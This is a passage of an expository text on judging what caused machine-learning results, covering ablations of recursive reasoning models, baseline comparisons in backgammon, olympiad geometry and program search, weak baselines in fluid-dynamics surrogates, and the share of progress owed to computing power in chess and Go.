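TRM uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two four-layer networks. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes. In each round, it updates the notes six times using the puzzle, the answer and the existing notes, then uses the notes to update the answer once. It runs three rounds per pass, for up to 16 passes. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, and 85.3% on hard mazes compared with HRM's 74.5%. On the hard Sudoku set, a version with 5 million parameters scored 87.4%, compared with HRM's 55.0%.

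The largest single gain came from removing a training shortcut. HRM saved memory by tracing errors back through only the last update of each module in a pass. Wang and colleagues justified this with a theorem that applies once the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that HRM's states were still changing when training applied the theorem. TRM traces errors back through a full round of updates. When she put the shortcut back into TRM, the model's Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

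She reversed seven of TRM's design choices in this way, one at a time. For example, going back to two separate networks lowered the score by 5.0 points, and going back to four layers lowered it by 7.9. The seven losses add up to 79 points, although TRM's whole advantage over HRM was 32.4. As with A and B, adding the losses counts some points more than once.

One of those choices also shows how much an ablation's result can depend on the problem. Transformers use self-attention, which determines which other cells each cell draws on, based on the input. Replacing it with a simpler layer that mixes cells in a fixed, learned pattern raised the Sudoku score from 74.7% to 87.4%. The same replacement lowered the score from 85.3% to zero on mazes and from 44.6% to 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1. Testing only on Sudoku could have made a change that suits small grids look like a general improvement.

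Other researchers have since used the loop. ARC Prize (2025) gave Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper its first prize, and the winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest combined parts based on TRM with a larger model. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) applies the loop to a network with a different kind of layer.

This is good evidence that the idea works in more than one network. There is weaker evidence that it works on other kinds of problem, since Sudoku, mazes and ARC are all grid puzzles, and TRM can give only one answer to each input. Jolicoeur-Martineau says nobody has explained why repeating a small network beats using a larger one. She suspects small networks are less prone to memorising scarce training data, but has no theory to support this.

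### Switching parts off in a trained network

Retraining a system for every ablation takes time, so researchers often change a finished network instead. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) did this with one published version of TRM. It scored 29.25% when it gave a single answer to each unaltered puzzle. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle raised the score to 40%, so more than a quarter of the final score depended on the voting.

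ARC Prize had found that voting mattered less in HRM, but its experiment reduced the number of votes and allowed two attempts, while Roye-Azar and colleagues removed voting and allowed one attempt.

They also gave TRM wrong or blank puzzle identifiers, and its score fell to zero. This follows from the design, because the identifier is the network's only information about which rule to apply. The result confirms that this trained network cannot handle an unfamiliar task, but a network trained to take the example pairs as input might not need identifiers. HRM's developers told ARC Prize that they had tried this, and that it worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles but worse than identifiers on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not check the claim.

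Roye-Azar and colleagues also scored TRM's answer after each round of updates. The score was 38.25% after the first round and 40.5% after the last, which agrees with ARC Prize's finding that repetition matters more in training than at test time. They studied only one version of TRM on one benchmark, so other versions may improve more in the later rounds.

Disabling a component in a trained network can give a very different result from training a network without it, as HRM's high-level module, H, shows. When Rodrigues and Kang kept erasing H's state while a trained HRM worked on Sudoku, the share of correct cells fell by 19.3 percentage points. Yet networks built without a separate H did about as well as HRM. These results can both be right, because the trained HRM learned to store its developing solution in H, while a network without H learns to store it somewhere else.

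The modules' roles also changed with the problem. In mazes, Rodrigues and Kang replaced L's state with one taken from a different maze, and the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth step onwards. Replacing H's state had little effect until the final step. So in mazes L held most of the unfinished route, which fits poorly with the description of H as the planner and L as the worker.

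They used another control that many ablations lack, a comparison with random removals. They could predict from HRM's internal states, with about 88% accuracy, whether a cell broke a Sudoku rule. Removing the directions in the network's state that carried this information did no more damage than removing random directions, so the test gave no evidence that HRM uses the information to solve the puzzle. Without the random comparison, even a small drop in performance could have been mistaken for such evidence.

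### Eight versions of one system

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how HRM's loop works on individual Sudoku puzzles. The average error over many puzzles falls smoothly with each pass, as if the network were gradually refining its answer. On a single puzzle, the error usually drops at first, stays level for many passes, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never does. Ren and Liu found that the state often settles near a wrong answer that breaks few rules and may stay there indefinitely. They call this guessing. HRM could even fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell.

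They tried three remedies. One added easier, partly solved puzzles to the training data. The second relabelled the digits to create nine equivalent versions of a puzzle. The third used ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. For relabelling and saved copies, the system took a vote among the answers. Ren and Liu scored every combination:

| Additions to HRM | Puzzles solved |
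|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| Easier puzzles | 59.9% |
| Saved copies | 64.2% |
| Relabelling | 73.2% |
| Easier puzzles and relabelling | 78.4% |
| Easier puzzles and saved copies | 79.3% |
| Saved copies and relabelling | 85.4% |
| All three | 96.9% |

The saved copies look most important when components are removed from the full system one at a time. The score falls by 18.5 points without them, compared with 17.6 without relabelling and 11.5 without the easier puzzles. But adding relabelling alone to plain HRM raises the score by 18.2 points, about twice the 9.2 gained by adding the saved copies alone. Averaged over all six orders of addition, relabelling contributes 18.55 points, the saved copies 14.5 and the easier puzzles 8.85, which add up to the full gain of 41.9.

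Relabelling contributes the most to the result but is the part most closely tied to the problem, because it depends on the digits in Sudoku being interchangeable. For mazes, Ren and Liu had to use a different trick, swapping the start and the finish. Saving copies of a network during training requires no knowledge of the puzzle, so it is a better candidate for a general method even though it contributes less.

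### Details in the code

The parts of a system that produce its result may not appear in the description of its algorithm. TRPO and its successor PPO are widely used reinforcement learning algorithms that keep a program's policy from changing too much in one update. TRPO sets an explicit limit on the change, while PPO uses a simpler rule, called clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its previous value. PPO generally performed better, and clipping was the obvious explanation.

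In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) noticed that the usual PPO code also included other changes, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually reducing the size of the training adjustments. They removed these changes from PPO, added them to TRPO, and compared both altered programs with the originals on simulated robots. This is the same four-way comparison as with A and B, where the two parts are the choice of algorithm and the code-level details. Most of PPO's advantage in reward came from the details. They also helped TRPO, so they were arguably more portable than the idea that had received the credit.

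### The same model in two harnesses

Sometimes the model stays the same and only the harness around it changes. In 2025 the company Poetiq built a harness that made a model repeatedly check and revise its answers. ARC Prize confirmed that this harness raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%.

Changing the harness raised Gemini's score by 23 points. But separating the harness's contribution from the model's takes four scores, and the other two would have to come from running a second model with and without the harness. If the second model gained nothing, the harness would depend on some ability that Gemini has and the other model lacks. If it gained as much as Gemini did, the harness would be useful beyond Gemini.

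Poetiq reported a similar improvement with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that the harness works with more than one model. However, ARC Prize described the refinement harnesses of that time as domain-specific. Poetiq's harness also raised the cost of running Gemini from $0.81 to about $31 per task, so some of the gain may have come from using more compute.

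## Could a simpler or older method have done as well?

An ablation removes parts from the new system. Researchers can also run a simpler or older method that never had those parts on the same task.

Suppose a new program solves 80 puzzles out of 100 and a plain method solves 80 with the same budget. The new parts then did not cause the success in the sense that matters to anyone hoping to reuse them, because the plain method got the same score without them. If the plain method solves only 60, the conclusion is less certain, because the new parts may be worth 20 puzzles or somebody may have run the plain method badly. A more careful group may get a higher score from the same plain method, so the reported advantage of a new system tends to shrink when other people rerun the method it was compared with.

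The opposite mistake also happens, and a well-known case of it concerns backgammon.

### How TD-Gammon learned

In backgammon, two players each move 15 pieces around a track of 24 points according to the roll of the dice. Landing on a lone enemy piece sends it back to the start. Once the two sides have passed each other, neither can send pieces back and the game becomes a pure race.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM published networks in 1992 that learned backgammon by self-play, and he developed them into TD-Gammon, one of the best players in the world. The "TD" stands for temporal-difference learning. The network takes a position s and returns V(s), its estimate of the chance of winning. After each move, training compares the estimate with the one for the next position, s′, and adjusts the network's weights w (its adjustable numbers):

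w ← w + α × (V(s′) − V(s)) × ∇V(s)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇V(s) lists how much V(s) would change if each weight changed slightly. If the estimate is 0.55 before a move and 0.70 after it, the difference is +0.15, and training slightly raises the estimate for the earlier position. When the game ends, the actual result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, replaces V(s′). Over many games, information about results passes from late positions to early ones.

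The full method also adjusts the estimates for positions further back, multiplying the adjustment by a factor λ for each move back. If λ is 0.7, the position one move earlier gets 70% of the adjustment and the one before that gets 49%. The network therefore learns from every move, whereas a method that uses only the final result learns once per game.

### Pollack and Blair's plain method

Pollack and Blair (1996) pointed out in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* that TD-Gammon had not yet led to similar breakthroughs, even in other games, though temporal-difference learning later spread far beyond backgammon. They suspected that much of TD-Gammon's success came from the nature of backgammon itself. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, they tested this by using hill-climbing, a much cruder method, to train almost the same network as one of Tesauro's, with 20 hidden units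 (the intermediate units between input and output).

Their program began with every weight at zero. In each round it added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, and the two played a few games. If the challenger won, it could replace the champion. The program never estimated the chance of winning or worked out which weights to change.

The first version improved quickly and then stalled, because dice often let a worse player win a short match. Pollack and Blair made two changes. Games came in pairs with the same dice and the order of play reversed, and a winning challenger moved the champion only slightly:

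new champion = 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

They also required challengers to win a larger share of games as training went on, at first three out of four and eventually seven out of eight. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. Their best player won about 45%.

The method was sensitive to its schedule. When Pollack and Blair repeated the run ten times with the same schedule, only one of the ten players was competitive. All ten were competitive once the schedule depended on how often challengers were winning. Even a very simple method may need tuning before it is a useful baseline.

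Pollack and Blair attributed the success to the way backgammon games unfold. Dice push the players into varied positions, so a program playing itself can't keep repeating one narrow kind of game. Draws are impossible, and the result stays open for a long time. When they played out positions from the champion's games 200 times each with different dice, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85% while the two sides were still in contact. Almost every move could therefore affect the result, whereas in many other games an early blunder leaves nothing to learn from.

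They also ran a controlled test of self-play. Players trained against a fixed opponent, whether weak, medium or strong, ended up worse than players trained against their own current champion, which was always at about the right level. This supports the claim about self-play, but the claim about backgammon's dynamics remained a conjecture because they did not try both learning methods on games with and without these features.

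They concluded from this that temporal-difference learning gave some advantage but "was not essential" to Tesauro's success. However, they couldn't get his 1992 networks to play against, so they compared their player with those networks through other programs. Tesauro's 1989 and 1992 networks had similar scores against the program Gammontool, and Pubeval came from an improved version of the 1989 method. They inferred that Pubeval was probably stronger than the 1992 networks, and that a player that won 45% of its games against Pubeval must be close to those networks in strength.

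### Tesauro's reply

Tesauro still had the networks, and *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998) reports the results of playing each one against Pubeval for 10,000 games. The network with 20 hidden units won 55.7% of its games, and even a smaller one with 10 hidden units won 50.7%, so Pubeval was not the stronger player.

Dice let weak players win often, so even the small gap between Pollack and Blair's 40–45% and Tesauro's 56% reflects a large difference in skill. Tesauro estimated that one percentage point against Pubeval equalled about 35 points in the rating system used for human tournaments. By his estimate, the gap was roughly 400 points for a player that won 45% and 550 for one that won 40%, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one.

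The comparison may have understated how much better Tesauro's network was than hill-climbing. The network had learned to play for double-value wins, which meant losing some games it could have won at ordinary value, but the test counted every win the same. By Tesauro's 1992 account, it had also trained on only about 100,000 games, while hill-climbing played at least 200,000, because each of Pollack and Blair's 100,000 rounds took at least two games.

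Tesauro also rebuilt the hill-climbing program, and his best version won 41% of its games. Its weights were still very small when it stopped improving. A network with small weights behaves almost like a weighted sum of its inputs, so its hidden units add little. Pubeval is itself a pair of weighted sums. Tesauro's working hypothesis was that hill-climbing had found only a strategy close to a weighted sum, while temporal-difference learning had found how the features of a position interact.

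So hill-climbing did not match temporal-difference learning, which accounted for a large part of the playing strength. But hill-climbing still got surprisingly far, as Tesauro agreed, which is a reason to think backgammon suits self-play unusually well. Neither result covers the finished TD-Gammon, which also had hand-made backgammon features and looked several moves ahead.

### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

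AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, proves geometry theorems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Its deduction engine derives everything it can from the given facts. When the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests new points to add to the diagram.

Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The engine deduces nothing useful from the triangle alone. The language model then proposes D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can show that they have the same angles, which completes the proof. Olympiad problems may need several such points, and the choice is unlimited, so adding points has been a central difficulty since people first programmed computers to prove geometry theorems in the 1950s.

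Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how the engine combines two methods. A deductive database applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" until nothing new appears. An algebraic component writes facts about angles, ratios and distances as linear equations and solves them together. To train the language model, they generated random diagrams, let the engine derive theorems, and traced each theorem back to the facts it needed. Any point that the proof used but the theorem's statement didn't mention became an example of a useful point to add. This gave 100 million theorems, 9 million of them with added points, without using any human proofs.

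AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards. Google DeepMind (2024) compared this with 10 for the previous best approach, Wu's method. Trinh and colleagues also tested AlphaGeometry's deduction engine without the language model. The deductive database alone solved 7 problems, and the full engine solved 14 without any added points. With points chosen by hand-written rules and computing resources matched to AlphaGeometry's, the engine solved 18. The comparison with Wu's method therefore overstates the language model's advantage, which was 7 problems over the strongest baseline in the paper rather than 15.

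### Rerunning Wu's method

Wu's method dates from 1978 and is the work of the mathematician Wen-Tsün Wu (not the developer of KataGo). It turns geometry into algebra. In the triangle above, put B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y). The condition AB = AC becomes

x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y²

which simplifies to x = 1. So A lies directly above the midpoint of BC, and the two halves of the triangle are mirror images. On harder problems there are many equations, and the method uses those for the given facts to eliminate variables, one after another, from the equation for the conclusion. If this reduces the conclusion to 0 = 0, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases such as a "triangle" whose corners lie on one line. The calculation is usually unreadable as a proof.

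In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues translated the problems by hand for an existing geometry program and ran Wu's method again. They couldn't translate 4 of the 30 problems, but the method solved 15 of the rest, 14 of them in less than five seconds each on a laptop. Trinh and colleagues had allowed up to 48 hours per problem and got 10, so the difference probably comes from the translation or the software setup rather than a lack of time.

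Running Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, and stopping when either found a proof, solved 21 problems. Sinha and colleagues call this a classic method, which is only partly fair because the engine's algebraic component was new in AlphaGeometry and had doubled the number of problems that the deductive database could solve. So although 21 problems can be solved without a language model, this doesn't show that the methods available before AlphaGeometry could have solved as many.

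Wu's method solved fewer problems overall, but it solved two of the five that AlphaGeometry had missed, so the two methods together solved 27.

### Adding points without a neural network

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with a much simpler method. Their first program added points at random and reran the deduction engine, thousands of times if necessary. It solved 25 of the 30 problems.

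Their full system, HAGeo, chooses points by looking for coincidences. It calculates the coordinates of everything in the diagram and checks, for instance, whether three lines meet at one point or whether the midpoint of a segment lies on a circle. Such coincidences usually have a reason, so these points are good candidates. HAGeo picks several of them at random, adds them to the diagram, and runs the engine. It solved 28 problems on ordinary processors, with no neural network. Duan and colleagues, who published the work at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, also reported that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs was wrong, because one step relied on an unproved claim that three points lie on a line.

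| Method | Solved (of 30) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method, first report | 10 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Deduction engine alone | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method, rerun | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine and Wu's method | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 (24 on the recount) | Trinh and colleagues |
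| New engine with random points | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| New engine with HAGeo's points | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

The table doesn't show whether AlphaGeometry's language model was better than chance, because Duan and colleagues changed the engine too. Their engine took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, so it could try far more points in the same time. It could also reason about two differently defined points that turn out to be the same, which AlphaGeometry's could not. To judge the language model, somebody would have to run its suggestions and random points through the same engine.

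Duan and colleagues collected a larger set of 409 olympiad problems with difficulty ratings, but their comparison on it has a similar flaw. AlphaGeometry solved 43.3%, random points 49.9% and HAGeo 64.3%. To fit AlphaGeometry onto one 64-core machine, they cut the number of partial solutions it kept at each stage from 512 to 16 and halved the depth of its search. They also stopped every engine run after 60 seconds, a limit that a slow engine reaches much more often.

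HAGeo and random points used the same engine and the same number of attempts, so the gap between them is a fair measure of the value of looking for coincidences. On the easiest group of problems, HAGeo solved 141 and random points solved 127. On a harder group of 71, HAGeo solved 29 and random points solved 13.

### What hindsight and a small test set do

The 30 problems come from contests held between 2000 and 2022, and their solutions are public. After January 2024, everyone working on the task also knew which five AlphaGeometry had missed, and that added points plus a fast engine were enough to solve most of the 30. A later group can then tune its rules and settings to those problems, even unintentionally. If a simple method matches AlphaGeometry in 2025, a neural network wasn't necessary for that score, but people still might not have found the simple method in 2023, when the best hand-written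 rules solved only 18 problems even with AlphaGeometry's own engine.

Someone choosing a tool should use the simpler method, whatever its date. The date does matter when assigning credit, because later groups built partly on AlphaGeometry's division of labour and its algebraic engine.

Thirty problems are also very few. If they were a random sample of olympiad geometry, a score of 25 would have a standard error of about two problems, so most of the differences between neighbouring rows of the table could be due to chance. By the count that Sinha and colleagues use, the average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of them, so the claims to have reached or passed "gold-medal level" depend on one or two problems.

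The set also isn't a random sample, because it contains only the problems that Trinh and colleagues could express in their geometry language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), which presents the system's successor, reports that the original AlphaGeometry solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000, far below its 83% (25 out of 30) on the smaller set. The successor solved 84% of the full set and all 30 problems in the smaller one, so the smaller set can no longer distinguish between the best systems.

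Testing on new problems is the best protection against rules that merely fit the old set. HAGeo solved one IMO problem from 2024 and one from 2025, each in under 20 seconds. This is evidence that its rules do more than fit the old set, but two problems are too few to settle the question.

### Searching for programs with a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to write and improve programs. It starts from a program and an automatic test that scores every program. A language model receives some earlier programs, chosen partly for their scores and partly for their variety, and writes a new version. The system scores and stores this version, then repeats the cycle. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, works similarly. It divides its programs into separate populations, uses several language models, often edits a program instead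 of rewriting it, and has tens of settings.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks is to fit 26 circles of any sizes into a square of side 1, without overlaps, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A program outputs the centres and radii, and checking them takes a few lines of code. AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.63586, slightly more than the previous record of 2.634. It also improved the best known figures on other mathematical problems. A new record is a real result, but we can learn little from it about whether the elaborate search was necessary.

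Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two plain methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems:

- Random sampling gives the language model the same request over and over and keeps the best program. It has no settings of its own.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, then asks for 20 more while showing the model three programs from the last batch, and continues for ten batches before starting afresh. It picks the three at random from those that ran without errors, so it never favours the better ones.

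All three methods used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the same brief instructions and $20 of model calls per problem. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied on two. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Both sampling methods can test many programs at once, so they finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve. Risi works at Sakana AI and Gideoni did part of the research there, so a wish to discredit a competitor is unlikely to explain the results.

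The experiments were expensive, so ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, which limits the test because its results vary between runs. In a separate test on the circles, with the same brief instructions, it reached its best known total in only one of three runs.

### Where the plain methods fell short

ShinkaEvolve did better than sequential sampling on three of the nine problems, but two of the gaps were tiny. On the circle-packing problem, for example, it reached 2.63598 against 2.63590, and sequential sampling caught up when allowed to spend more than $20. The gap was larger on the third problem, which asks how strongly a function can overlap with itself, where ShinkaEvolve reached 0.8955 against 0.8795.

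The biggest shortfall was on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians had an arrangement of 592 spheres before AlphaEvolve found one of 593. Both plain methods reached only 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. On this problem, language models tend to write out an arrangement from scratch instead of extending a known one.

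AlphaEvolve must have had something on this problem that the 20-dollar searches lacked. Because the system is closed, nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell whether it was the search method, the budget, the starting program or advice from mathematicians. Gideoni and colleagues think AlphaEvolve probably spent far more and drew on more expert knowledge, so they list its scores for reference but leave them out of the ranking. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, which is informative because the plain method probably had the smaller budget. AlphaEvolve's wins on the other five are not evidence for its search method.

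Results on other tasks were mixed. Sequential sampling beat a specialised system called AIDE in six of ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, but random sampling beat it in only two. Both simple methods also needed one component that more complex systems add, a step that feeds error messages back to the model, because their first programs almost never ran.

On another task, each system had to design a procedure for answering competition mathematics questions with a small language model. A still older method, asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, beat the procedures that the automated searches first selected. The searches had scored each candidate on a small, noisy test and kept the highest scorer, which favours lucky candidates over good ones. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the promising candidates a second time, random sampling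 found a procedure about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

### The instructions and the formulation

ShinkaEvolve's usual instructions for the circle-packing problem include expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre and using a particular optimisation package. With these hints it reached its best known total in all three runs, compared with one of three without them. If only ShinkaEvolve had received the hints in a comparison, its search would have been credited with the experts' knowledge.

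Giving every method the same hints doesn't fully solve this problem. Both plain methods did slightly worse with ShinkaEvolve's hints than without them. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the hints were written in response to mistakes that only ShinkaEvolve makes.

How a problem was formulated had an even larger effect. One of the nine problems concerns a limit on how tightly a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) can both be confined. The standard approach builds candidate functions from a few fixed components and searches for the best mixture. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both plain methods all reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the components to avoid numerical errors and allowed four more of them. Every method they ran then reached 0.3482. The new formulation improved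 the result roughly twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

Gideoni and colleagues also did the reverse, forbidding circles with a radius above 0.1. All three methods then stopped at the same total, 2.514. When very different searches stop at the same value, the limit probably comes from the way people set up the problem. This is well supported at a budget of 20 dollars a problem. They expect it to hold for larger budgets, and cite a 2026 project that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving theorems.

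### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

These cases each involve a few systems, but *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) covers a whole field. Engineers predict the motion of air, water and other fluids by solving partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies across space. Standard programs for this are accurate but slow, and many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the answers faster.

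McGreivy and Hakim found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard method, and the network was faster in 76. They checked whether each comparison followed two rules, and 60 of the 76 (79%) broke at least one.

Their first rule is to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver divides space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster, rougher answer. Suppose a solver needs 100 seconds on a fine two-dimensional grid, and a network gives a rougher answer in one second. The network is 100 times faster than the solver on that grid, but the solver could also use a coarser one. Halving the number of grid points in each direction and the number of time steps cuts the solver's work by a factor of eight. Doing this three times cuts the work by a factor of 512, and the running time to about 0.2 seconds. If the solver's answer is still as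 accurate as the network's, the solver is faster.

The second rule is to compare the network with an efficient standard method for the equation. Some articles used a solver far slower than the best one available. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with better baselines. The new baseline was at least 100 times faster than the original in nine of the ten, and it beat the network in seven. The network was still better in the other three, including the one from the most cited article in the survey.

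The ten were not a random sample, since McGreivy and Hakim focused on well-known articles with simple geometry. They also relied on their own expertise to decide which solvers were efficient, but gave articles the benefit of the doubt when unsure. The articles with fair comparisons tended to report smaller gains, as we would expect if weak baselines produced many of the large ones. Only four of the 82 articles reported that the network did worse than the baseline, and McGreivy and Hakim suspect that many other failures went unpublished.

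Their second rule is compatible with Pollack and Blair's recommendation that every learning method be "benchmarked against the weakest possible algorithm", because the two suit different purposes. If a very weak method matches the new one, the new parts were unnecessary, and the weaker the method, the more convincing this is. But beating another method is meaningful only if that method is strong.

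### Rules for a fair baseline

- Run both methods on the same task yourself, or against the same opponent. Don't infer a result from a chain of other people's scores.
- Give both the same information, including hints, starting programs and the formulation of the problem. If hints were written for one method, test both with and without them.
- State the budget in the unit that is scarce, such as money, hours, games or calls to a model, and hold it equal. Include the cost of training if the user will have to pay it.
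- If the methods trade accuracy for speed, compare them at equal accuracy or at equal speed.
- Spend similar effort on tuning and implementing both, and ask someone who knows the older method to check it.
- Keep shared components, such as a deduction engine, identical. Otherwise the result measures those components too.
- Repeat noisy runs and report the spread. For the mathematics questions, Gideoni and colleagues recommend at least 300 scored answers for a final result.
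- Fix both methods before choosing the test problems, and prefer problems that appeared afterwards.
- Report the strongest baseline in the abstract and the press release as well as in the results table.

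## How much of the gain came from computing power and data?

A successful system often combines a new method with far more compute than its predecessor had. One way to separate the two is to ask how much compute the old method would need to reach the same score:

efficiency ratio = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If the old method needs 100 processor-hours and the new one needs 25, the ratio is 4. Researchers usually call this ratio an algorithmic efficiency gain, but cleaner code, better tuning and domain knowledge can also raise it.

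### Why the ratio depends on scale

In this invented example, researchers measure how many processor-hours each method takes to reach three scores:

| Score | Old method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 250 | 50 | 5 |
| 80 | 5,000 | 250 | 20 |

Two groups can measure the same method correctly and still judge it differently because they have different amounts of computing time. A university group with 12 hours sees a saving of two hours, which could easily be chance, and would reasonably call the method a small engineering improvement. A company with 5,000 hours sees a twentyfold saving and may call the method a breakthrough.

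The ratio can also shrink with scale. For example, built-in domain knowledge may spare a small system from learning something that a large one learns easily. If the old method stops improving at a score of 75, the ratio is undefined at 80. A single figure is enough only when the ratio stays about the same at every scale, and one measurement can't establish that.

### Compute and progress in four fields

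Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to estimate the contribution of compute from historical records of systems' performance and the compute they used. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute, then calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. They measured chess and Go performance in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.

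| Field | Data points | Effect of ten times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 more Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 more Elo points | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | Error about 0.3°F smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87% |

Chess hardware and software improved over the same decades, so we can't conclude from this method that faster machines produced 88% of the progress. Suppose that each new chess program runs on a machine ten times faster than the last, which adds 140 points, and also has better software, which adds another 100. The line then rises by 240 points for every tenfold increase in compute and fits perfectly, with an R² of 100%, even though software supplied 100 of every 240 points gained.

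Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in part, crediting computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". To defend the claim that computing power caused the gains, they point to experiments within each field. American weather forecasters, for instance, can let a calculation run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show how much of the historical gain came from it.

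The individual figures also have problems. The chess analysis measures compute in positions examined per second, so it counts faster code as more computing power. In Go, the half of the variation that compute doesn't explain may reflect new methods, such as Monte Carlo tree search, but it also includes noise, because Thompson and colleagues inferred many ratings from games with handicap stones. For protein structure, they went through about 200 papers but could extract compute figures for only five systems, two of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold, so any estimate of compute's share is imprecise.

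### New chess programs on old computers

Chess allows a more direct test, since people can run a modern program at the speed of an old machine. Hippke (2021) describes doing this with Stockfish 8 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The program played at about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions, and still at about 3,000 when limited to the compute of a 1997 home computer. He estimated that it would fall to Kasparov's level on a personal computer on sale in 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997, and Hippke puts the difference in compute at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

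So software contributed far more than the 12% that a careless reading of R² would suggest. Hardware also mattered, since old programs become much stronger on modern machines. Separating the two contributions requires running the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. Existing rating lists are no substitute. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke searched a large list for an old program running on a modern machine and found none.

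The choice of opponents also affects the answer. When Stockfish's developers played new versions against old ones, version 13 came out 631 points ahead of version 3. Hippke found a gap of 379 points in a list that compares many different programs. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the larger gap corresponds to about 400 times the compute and the smaller one to about 37 times. The conversion is rough because the 242-point figure combines the effects of hardware and software.

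More recent chess programs can play well with little calculation during a game. EvilNalu (2025), in *Can phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess*, reports that Stockfish 17.1 performed at about 2,900 Elo when it examined only 100 positions per second. Deep Blue examined two million times as many. But Stockfish 17.1 evaluates positions with a neural network, which takes more work per position, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to train that network. EvilNalu also points out that a computer old enough to run at this speed would not have had enough memory to hold the network, so this software advance depended on better hardware.

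Even a perfect test on equal hardware would show only that the gain came from something other than the computing power used during play. A hundredfold software improvement in chess could still come largely from chess-specific tuning rather than a general insight.

### What KataGo saved

KataGo's case is more informative, because Wu tested its techniques separately. The fiftyfold saving is relative to ELF OpenGo. Wu estimates only about tenfold relative to Leela Zero, so even this well-documented ratio depends heavily on which older system KataGo is compared with. He calculated both figures from the size of each program's network and the number of times the program ran it, a crude measure meant to cancel out differences in hardware. He lacked the resources for a direct comparison with AlphaZero, whose main Go run took the equivalent of 41 years on one of Google's specialised processors.

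These are the factors by which training time rose when Wu removed each technique:

| Technique | Wu's classification | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the whole board inside the network | General | 1.60 |
| Varying the amount of search | General | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | General | 1.30 |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves | General | 1.25 |
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 1.65 |
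| Go features and endgame shortcuts | Go-specific | 1.55 |

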